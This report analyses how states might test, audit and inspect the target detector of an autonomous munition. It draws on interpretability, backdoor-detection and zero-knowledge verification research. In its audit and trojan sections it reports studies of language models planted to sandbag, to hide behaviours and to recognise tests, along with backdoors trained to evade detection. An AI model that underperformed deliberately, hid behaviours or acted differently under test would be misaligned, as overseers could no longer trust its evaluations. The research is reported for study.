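In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that simulation logs, hardware-in-the-loop results and flight data can support a legal review. He describes a four-hour flight in February 2026 in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software carried out an operator's commands on a General Atomics drone. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. Flights like these show whether software follows commands and works with the aircraft. To learn about targeting, testers would also have to count mistaken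 identifications.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some language models now recognise when they are being tested. This concerns weapons that contain such models, not simple detectors that only turn pixels into scores.

### Accuracy in new conditions

Recent measurements suggest how much accuracy a detector can lose when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared road-scene detectors in clear weather and in worse conditions. The detector YOLO11m lost 24% of its clear-weather mAP in rain, 24% in snow and 54% at night, but held up in fog. The largest loss in the study was 57.5%, also at night.

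For the tank-hunter, a lower mAP could mean missed tanks, false targets or both, and the false targets are the main danger to civilians. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in thermal images. On one dataset, the share of detections that were wrong rose from 3% to 76% when the training images came from elsewhere. The camera's automatic contrast adjustment could also make a detector suddenly lose its target.

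Neither study involved tanks. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used an image generator to add camouflage to pictures of 15 vehicle classes because real pictures of camouflaged military vehicles are hard to collect and label. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested ready-made detectors on military targets. Extra training on civilian drone footage modestly improved results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground. The study concluded that training on pictures from the intended setting is still crucial. It also called "reasonable performance" in a military operation an open question, so whoever writes the tank-hunter's specification has no accepted error rate to use.

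Better training can recover some of the loss. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a method that reached an mAP of 65.2 in rain at dusk, against 33.2 for an earlier method. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) generated artificial aerial pictures to adapt detectors to new places, which improved vehicle detection by 4% to 23% over training on the original pictures alone. But the state then has to test the retrained detector.

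*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* explores setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather, a remedy that needs no retraining. The tank-hunter might use 0.90 on a clear day and 0.80 in snow. Its reviewers would then have to approve each threshold based on its own false-alarm rate, as well as the software that detects whether it is snowing. Real pictures for testing those rates are scarce. One set of foggy road scenes has 101 images, and even no errors on them would support only a claim that the error rate is below about 3%.

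### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. An engineer describes a set of inputs and a limit on the network's output. A program then tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

A toy network takes two pixel values as input, *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its only neuron computes *h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*), and the score is *s* = 0.5*h* + 0.1. The smallest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The score therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.65, which shows that no picture in the set can reach 0.90 without the need to test each one.

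In larger networks, the calculated ranges become too wide because one pixel affects many neurons and simple range arithmetic treats those neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons both equal 2*a*, their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −0.4 to 0.4. Splitting the range of *a* in two and repeating the calculation for each half narrows this to between −0.2 and 0.2. Verification programs split the problem repeatedly, so the number of cases can grow very quickly.

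The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that generate turn advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Engineers can state important rules exactly in terms of those inputs, such as that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead at a certain distance and approaching. Researchers wrote ten such rules. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. An annual competition now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

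The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, so size alone might not prevent verification of the tank-hunter's detector. But most of the image problems cover tiny sets of inputs. A typical one is to determine whether a single photograph's label can change if every pixel is allowed to change by 1/255 of its full range (one step in an ordinary image file).

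The problem closest to the tank-hunter uses a simplified version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one box still identifies the original object after small changes to the image. This guards against missing an object, but a guarantee against false targets matters more for the tank-hunter.

A proof about small pixel changes also starts from a photograph that a person has already labelled. It does not cover a photograph of the same vehicle from the other side, because nearly every pixel is different. For the excavator that scored 0.94, a program might prove that every slightly altered version of the picture also scores above 0.90. The proof would be correct, but the munition would still attack the excavator. A proof about tanks in general would need an exact description that fits every picture of a tank and no other picture, and writing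 that description would require already having solved the recognition problem.

Some problems in the competition model real-world changes more closely. In one, the camera moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, researchers attach a second network that draws a vehicle on the road ahead from five numbers, and try to prove a claim about the two networks together. The proof would cover every picture the second network can draw from the permitted numbers, but only testing can establish whether those pictures resemble what a real camera would record.

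Networks also label more pictures correctly than verifiers can guarantee, even when researchers train the networks specifically to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but the best verifier could guarantee a correct label under changes of 2/255 for only 66.0%. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, with a guarantee under changes of 8/255 for 35.5%.

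Eight of the thirteen verifiers, including the winner, returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that can be checked independently. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round numbers.

### Limits that a separate monitor can enforce

The limits on area and time don't have to depend on the detector. Engineers can put a run-time monitor, a small program that ideally has its own processor, between the detector and the arming circuit. It permits an attack only if

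*d* ≥ *u*, and *t* ≤ *T*, and *n* < *N*

where *t* and *T* are the flight time and its limit, as before, *d* is how far inside the permitted area the target is, *u* is the largest expected error in its position, *n* is the number of attacks so far and *N* is the number allowed. If the position could be wrong by 40 metres, the monitor refuses any target less than 40 metres inside the boundary. (The tank-hunter destroys itself in its first attack, so the count matters only for a drone that carries several weapons.)

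Such a program can be short and needs no learned weights. Engineers can read every line, test values just above and below each limit, and use established methods to prove that the program never permits an attack outside those limits. The proof still holds when the detector changes, as long as the monitor and its wiring stay the same. Mako reports that companies are building monitors in line with ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for run-time assurance. If the main software leaves its tested limits, the monitor can switch the system to a fallback mode or return control to an operator.

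The proof assumes that the monitor's inputs are correct. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could make a target in the next village appear to be inside the area. The monitor also applies whatever area the crew has loaded. An excavator inside that area passes all three conditions. The limits can reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the detector scores, but they don't make it better at telling civilian vehicles from tanks.

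### Who oversees the testing in the United States

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update to the directive, aiming to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if the new version compressed testing.

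The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. (A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the same audit, gives the starting figure as 126 rather than 89.) The land warfare team, which would probably oversee a weapon like the tank-hunter, went from 19 posts to 4 and then to 5. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

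GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff said they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, according to the Warren letter. By August, according to the same letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations on testing policy that GAO made in December 2025.

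Congress may expand DOT&E's duties. A Senate panel approved a bill in 2026 that would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

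GAO also surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teams apply the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

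## Can the targeting criteria be read from inside the model?

A test can show that the tank-hunter's detector gives excavators a score of 0.94, but not why. The training pictures may be the reason. Suppose the manufacturer photographed most of its tanks on an exercise ground, in churned mud among their own track marks. The network could then have learned to respond to the mud as well as the vehicle, which would help explain a high score for excavators in a wet quarry. If so, the munition would probably also attack machines on building sites, and it might miss a tank on a motorway.

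An inspector who has the weights can run the network on any picture and record every number it computes to produce the score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), two networks can give the same outputs through very different calculations, and one may rely on a brittle shortcut. The inspector wants to tell such networks apart before the shortcut fails in the field.

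### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to the score. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score among the values in the network's last layer, then divides each share among the values in the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the output:

*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output for picture *x*, and each *R* is one pixel's share of that output. If the output for a picture of an excavator were 0.94, with 0.30 coming from the pixels on the excavator and 0.64 from the muddy ground around it, the inspector would have good reason to suspect that the network was relying mostly on the mud.

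Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to two classifiers that both recognised horses accurately. For a deep neural network, it highlighted the horse and rider. For an older type of classifier, the area it highlighted most strongly in some pictures was the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag made the older classifier much less confident that a picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from car to horse. Such shortcuts are named after Clever Hans, a real horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

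Nobody can carefully check heat maps for thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that sorts the maps into groups. The software exposed a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when they looked at the maps themselves. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that engineers had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

A heat map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also made maps for networks trained on randomly assigned labels. Some popular methods produced much the same map regardless, because they were in effect tracing the edges of objects. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the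 tested methods fully passed. An inspector using a method that failed might be reassured by a neat outline of a tank even if the network's weights were random.

Newer methods do better on this check. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which come from a network designed to be easier to interpret, change greatly when its weights are randomised. But passing is only a minimum requirement. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that an internal feature is often most active on a part of the picture that isn't what activates it. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but needed eyes and a nose as well. Similarly, a feature that is most active on a turret might depend on the mud below it.

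### Swapping the background

Altering an image gives firmer evidence of what a network relies on than colouring the parts that seem to matter. MSTAR is a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. It covers ten types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, and networks name the type correctly about 99% of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the ground that remained around it. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

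These results show that the ground can identify the vehicle, but a network trained on whole images might ignore that clue. An earlier study that Shaya summarises tested one such network. Removing the background cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when the vehicle was hidden (27%). Part of that drop may have come from the blank surroundings, which were unlike anything in training. In another study, researchers replaced the background with different ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

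In new places, using the background can make a network less accurate. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes and tested them in three cluttered ones. The network that used whole images was right 22.8% of the time, while one trained and tested on the vehicle alone was right 30.8% of the time. Shaya also tested a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, in case the pretraining made it rely more on the vehicle. With the vehicle removed, this network was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the first, so it was getting even more information from the ground. The two networks' ordinary test scores were almost the same, so a reviewer who saw only those scores would not have noticed this difference.

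An inspector could test the tank-hunter the same way, by pasting an image of one tank onto mud, grass and tarmac and comparing the detector's scores. This doesn't require access to the weights, but someone has to suspect that the detector relies on mud, and it could have learned many other shortcuts.

### Probes

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, *h*, to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something about the picture from those numbers. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there mud?", it computes

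*ŷ* = *g*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of multipliers, *b* is a constant and *g* turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The inspector labels perhaps 2,000 pictures as muddy or not, records *h* for each, and lets a training program adjust *w* and *b* until the predictions match the labels. The detector's own weights stay as they are. If the probe is then right about 95% of new pictures, information about mud is present in that layer.

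The detector may still not use it. Imagine a layer with only two values, *h*₁, which is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a tank, and *h*₂, which is 1 if it contains churned mud. Two detectors compute their scores from this layer:

- detector A: *s* = 0.94*h*₁
- detector B: *s* = 0.50*h*₁ + 0.44*h*₂

A probe that reads *h*₂ will detect the mud perfectly in both, although A does not use it. Barez and colleagues explain that real networks also carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already reviewed the method's limitations for language models, where it first became popular.

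A probe can also mislead in the other direction, by learning to answer the question on its own from irrelevant details. The usual safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well as the first, the first probe's score means little. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests to a language model scored 99.6% on data like its training data and 29.5% on a different set of harmful requests.

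### Changing the internal values

To find out whether the detector uses the mud, the inspector has to change the value that represents it and watch the score. One way is to remove whatever the probe was reading:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

In the two-value example, *w* is (0, 1), so the values for a tank in mud change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The rest of the network then runs on the new values, and Detector A's scores never change.

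| Picture | Score from A | Score from B | Score from B with mud removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in mud | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Tank on tarmac | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mud without a tank | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

If every tank on a training ground stood in mud, the two detectors would pass the same tests. The intervention distinguishes them using only pictures of tanks in mud.

In a real network, mud would not have a value of its own. It would be spread over hundreds of values that also represent other things. The inspector can look for a concept direction, which is the average difference between two groups of pictures:

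*v* = average *h* with mud − average *h* without mud

Adding a multiple of *v* to the network's internal values for a picture of an excavator on clean concrete should make the network compute as if the picture showed mud. If the score climbs from 0.40 to 0.92, the detector responds to something that *v* represents. The inspector would still have to check that the detector is responding to mud, because muddy pictures may also be darker or wetter than the others.

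Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that influence a model's answers. They split the internal values of a language model that answers "true" or "false" into about 16,000 features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%.

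An unchanged score is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have a second route to the same information, so removing one route has no visible effect. Removal can also be incomplete, or damage something else that the score depends on.

Software can suggest directions that no inspector has thought of, by finding a large set of features from which it can rebuild the model's internal values. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to make an image model more accurate, but warns that the features most important for rebuilding the values are not necessarily the ones that help the model's predictions.

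### Blind audits of language models

In all these examples the researchers could check their own answers, which an inspector can't do. Blind audits, in which one team plants a fault and another has to find it, are therefore more relevant. Marks and colleagues ran one on a language model in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) followed their example in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but added models without the planted fault that had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

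Taylor and colleagues gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. With 160 person-hours and tools that included probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the underperforming ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would probably have got two or three right. The probes identified one of the underperforming models, but they also responded to odd habits in the models.

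A larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gives the model many varied openings of text to complete. Tools that examine internal values helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced.

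The tank-hunter's detector can't hold a conversation, so an auditor could not use the approach that worked best. But the detector does only one job, and "mud" is easier to define than a hidden motive, and it can be photographed.

### Planted faults in image models

Results on image models are more encouraging. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, by Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), the organisers gave entrants an image classifier with planted triggers. It might, for instance, label a picture containing a fork as a cicada. Entrants had to produce images or captions from the model that would help ordinary people pick the right trigger from eight options. One entry beat the best earlier method, with which people had chosen correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

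There were also four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries identified all of them. One of the two used concept directions made from words instead of example pictures, and listed the concepts to which the suspect model was more sensitive than a clean model. An inspector with a clean detector for comparison could try "mud", "tyres" or "red cross" on the tank-hunter in the same way. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin, remained hard to find.

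The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams wrote software to detect backdoors, and testers ran it on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and works best on small models. Trigger inversion, arguably the more successful, searches for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer when pasted onto many pictures. In the tank-hunter, such a search might recover the painted mark that testing with ordinary pictures would miss.

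The testers scored each entry by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best trigger-inversion results for image classifiers were between 0.91 and 0.93 in 2020 and early 2021, and 0.86 in a September 2022 round. For object detectors, which do the same job as the tank-hunter's network, the best results were 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per object detector, but one team cut this to a few hundred seconds.

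A flagged weapon would often have no backdoor. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored builds and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that one build in a hundred has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 builds, it would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored builds and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only one flagged build in twelve would have a backdoor. The owning state could investigate all 108, but 99 false accusations between rival states would probably end the inspection regime.

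Some of the false alarms would still be useful. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural" trojans by learning accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these can be exploited just like planted ones. A target detector that responds to mud has this kind of fault, which could endanger an excavator driver whether or not anyone intended it.

The scores also depended on conditions that an inspector might not have. Many entries learned from models already labelled as clean or backdoored, and easily became too specialised to one round of the competition. Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent. One of the TrojAI teams showed that an attacker can train a backdoor to defeat the usual search.

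### How much could an inspector conclude?

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a behaviour that no efficient inspection will find, even with access to all the weights.

Barez and colleagues say that analysis of a model's internals is most needed when an inspector wants to certify that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't rule it out. They also warn that current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, and recommend that auditors state exactly how much they examined. For the tank-hunter, an auditor would write "we found no response to mud in the last ten layers" instead of "the detector does not respond to mud".

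Sceptics doubt that such findings could support an agreement between states. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that arms inspectors have always relied on physical signals that an outsider could measure, and that research into how neural networks work has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. The blind audits support this view, since skilled teams did badly when someone was trying to mislead them. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about image models, concluding that current methods may already be practical for finding combinations of ordinary objects that make a model fail.

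The two views mostly concern different users. The researchers found the source tag on the horse pictures, which nobody had hidden. A state checking its own retrained detector is in a similar position. It could swap backgrounds, scan for triggers and test a list of suspicious concepts on every new build, then add what it finds to the next set of test pictures. It could also order a more readable design from the start. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a radar recogniser whose output is a sum of contributions from physically meaningful parts of the echo.

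A foreign inspector would need the model's weights for most of this work, and the host may have prepared the model for the visit. Few hosts would hand over the weights, because an enemy could use the findings to evade the weapon. For example, an enemy that learned the detector relies on mud would know to hose down its tanks.

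## Can inspectors check a weapon without learning its secrets?

The host state has good reason to show foreign inspectors as little as possible, because an enemy who knew the tank-hunter's exact targeting criteria could disguise its tanks. But the less inspectors see, the easier it is for the host to present a munition prepared for the visit.

Britain and Norway ran into this second problem in December 2010, when they rehearsed an inspection of nuclear warhead dismantling. A Norwegian team played the inspectors at a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site. For security reasons, the hosts would not discuss how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge how well their seals or radiation detector would work. They left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable inspection strategy, according to the two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*.

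### A green light or a red light

Arms controllers have mostly tried to solve this problem with information barriers, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway began building one in 2007 and first tried two prototypes in the field in June 2009 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). A later version measures gamma rays from plutonium and works out the ratio of the isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. It shows only whether that ratio is above an agreed threshold.

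In 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and in 2014 it tested an improved analysis on standard samples. The device remained a research tool, and the team still had to work out how to interpret a result when the object's composition was unknown and the measurement took place outside a laboratory.

The host must make sure that the inspection device can't reveal anything secret, while the inspector must establish that it works as designed and that its results are genuine. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's "authentication". The device will probably stay with the host before an inspection, which gives the host time to tamper with it. Afterwards the host will not want it to leave, because it has handled secret data. The electronics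 that hide the data also give both sides more to examine. The UK-Norway team wrote its software in two programming languages, partly to find out which version would be easier to authenticate.

Random selection can help both sides trust the equipment. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a procedure in which the inspector makes a batch of detectors and secretly records how each one scatters laser light, so that the inspector can recognise a substitute. The host then picks some at random and takes them apart. An inspector of tank-hunters could similarly bring twenty file readers and let the host pick ten to dismantle.

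One of the remaining readers could compare a munition's files with the reviewed build and show a green light if they match. It could also check agreed properties, such as a threshold of at least 0.90. Glaser and colleagues call these properties "attributes" and warn that a host who knows them also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. For example, a tank-hunting munition with an unapproved detector and a threshold of 0.90 would pass if the reader checked only the threshold.

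Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if the inspector gets enough of them. Suppose the inspector can show the munition any picture, and a light turns green whenever the munition would attack. The inspector prepares pictures of a tank in 1,000 shades of paint, from the most visible to the least. If the score falls steadily from shade to shade, ten answers are enough to find the first shade that hides the tank, because each answer halves the number of shades left to check. The barrier should therefore give one answer for a whole batch of pictures.

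### Comparing a warhead with a template

An inspector can instead compare the whole object with a template, a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. This can expose many more kinds of cheating than checking attributes, but the measurements would normally reveal the warhead's design. In 2012 Glaser and colleagues proposed a method in which nobody records the secret measurement, and they illustrated it with marbles.

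A host has two small bags and wants to show that they contain equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that the buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and the inspector counts again. Equal totals show that the bags held equal numbers, but the inspector can't work out that number without knowing how many marbles were already in the buckets.

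This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning one that establishes a claim and reveals nothing else. For a warhead, a beam of neutrons takes the place of the bags. The host secretly preloads each detector with the count that the reference warhead would leave missing:

(*N*max − *N*ref) + *N*item = *N*max, if *N*item = *N*ref

Here *N*max is the count with nothing in the beam, *N*ref the count behind the reference warhead, and *N*item the count behind the tested one. Suppose *N*max is 1,200 and the reference lets 400 neutrons register at one spot. The host preloads 800 there. An identical warhead brings the total to 1,200, as it does at every other spot, so the inspector sees a flat image. If somebody has removed material so that 500 neutrons register, the total is 1,300.

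A dishonest host could prepare a false preload to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the tested item. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in one round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. They used detectors without electronics, in which neutrons leave bubbles that both sides can count. An identical pattern produced the expected flat result. The method clearly detected a pattern reversed from left to right and patterns with one steel cube added or removed. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, and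 chance alone would produce that result about 1.3% of the time.

All this depends on having a genuine reference weapon. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes how to obtain one. Inspectors and hosts make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a deployed weapon at random and keep it under joint custody. The weapon is almost certainly real, because a state is unlikely to deploy fakes on its missiles.

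That reasoning doesn't work for the tank-hunter. A munition taken at random from a front-line unit is certainly a fielded weapon, but its targeting criteria may not be the ones that were reviewed. The reference would have to be a munition sealed at the review, as in the picture tests.

### What would replace the neutrons?

Software is easier to compare than warheads in that copies of a build are identical, so their hashes match and inspectors don't have to allow for manufacturing differences. But neutrons pass through the warhead itself, while a file comparison covers only the files that the munition's electronics supply.

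The closest equivalent of the neutron image is the set of scores that the sealed and fielded munitions give to the same pictures. The marble method could keep those scores secret. Suppose each munition reports its score in thousandths, from 0 to 999. For each picture the host prepares two copies of a random number. A simple circuit adds one copy to each munition's score and drops the thousands digit:

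- sealed munition: 940 + 377 = 1,317, shown as 317
- fielded munition with the same detector: 940 + 377 = 1,317, shown as 317
- fielded munition with an altered detector: 910 + 377 = 1,287, shown as 287

The inspector sees that the altered detector differs by 30 thousandths but never sees 940 or 910. As with the buckets, the inspector would open most of the prepared pairs to check that they match, and would randomly choose which copy goes to which munition. Every picture needs a new random number, because reusing one would reveal the differences between pictures.

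This extrapolates from the warhead protocol. Both sides would still have to trust the adding circuit, although it would be much simpler than a complete information barrier. They would also have to make sure the scores came from the detector the munition uses in flight.

### Proofs about a model that stays secret

Cryptographers can also do the whole comparison mathematically. The host first makes a commitment to the weights, which works like a sealed envelope. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give its two essential properties. It is "hiding", because it reveals nothing about the contents, and "binding", because the host can't later open it to show different contents. A simple version uses a hash:

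*c* = *H*( *W* ‖ *ρ* )

where *W* is the file of weights and *ρ* is a long random number. The host hands over *c* and keeps *W* and *ρ*.

The inspector then chooses a picture *x*. The host runs the detector on it and returns a result *y*, with a proof that the host knows weights *W* and a *ρ* that produce the commitment *c*, and that the network with those weights gives *y* for *x*. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights. Like earlier systems, *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inspector knows the network's architecture, so the host would have to reveal the number and size of its layers.

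A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a large part of the proof is showing that long sums are correct. Many systems do this with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the host claims that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. These numbers are the values of *h*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + *b* when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

1. The host adds up over *b* only and sends the result, *g*(*z*) = *h*(*z*, 0) + *h*(*z*, 1) = 3 + 4*z*. The inspector checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
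2. The inspector picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 23. The host sends *h*(5, *z*) = 11 + *z*, and the inspector checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The inspector picks another random number, say 7, which gives 18. The host opens the commitment at that single point to show that *h*(5, 7) really is 18.

A host who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at one point at most, so unless the inspector picks that point by chance, the next claim is false too, and the error remains at the final check. Real systems choose the random numbers from billions of possibilities or more. Checking the sum of four numbers took two rounds, and checking the sum of a million takes only about twenty. The host also adds random masks to its messages so that they don't reveal the weights.

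These proofs can also keep individual results secret. The host could prove that no more than three of 30,000 pictures of civilian vehicles score 0.90 or above, without revealing which ones. It could also commit to the mission data and prove that the threshold is at least 0.90, which a hash can't show. Proving the threshold may be the most practical use for the tank-hunter, because comparing a few numbers takes far less computation than proving what a whole network does.

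The host has to commit to a model before the inspector chooses the test pictures. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knew the test data in advance could train a model that was over 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind.

### How long does a proof take?

Proving a calculation takes much longer than doing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give several reasons in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips are fast because they use short, imprecise numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic with numbers up to about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the network. Sanjaya and colleagues found that an earlier system took 147.7 seconds to prove a small language model's processing of 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the processing itself.

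Their own system splits a network into sections and proves them in parallel, using shared commitments to show that each section starts from the values the previous one produced. This cut the time for VGG16, a well-known image classifier, from 67.0 to 20.6 seconds per picture. The proof was about one megabyte, and the verifier checked it in about a millisecond. The table adds results for other models, including a small detector of faked images from *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025).

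| Model | Computer | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector of faked images | Computing cluster | About 15 seconds per picture | *Towards Trustworthy AI* |
| AlexNet image classifier | 192 processor cores | 9.8 seconds per picture | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| VGG16 image classifier | 192 processor cores | 20.6 seconds per picture | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Language model, 13 billion weights | One A100 graphics chip | Just over 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
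| Gemma 4 language model, 31 billion weights | One H100 graphics chip | About 0.02 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |

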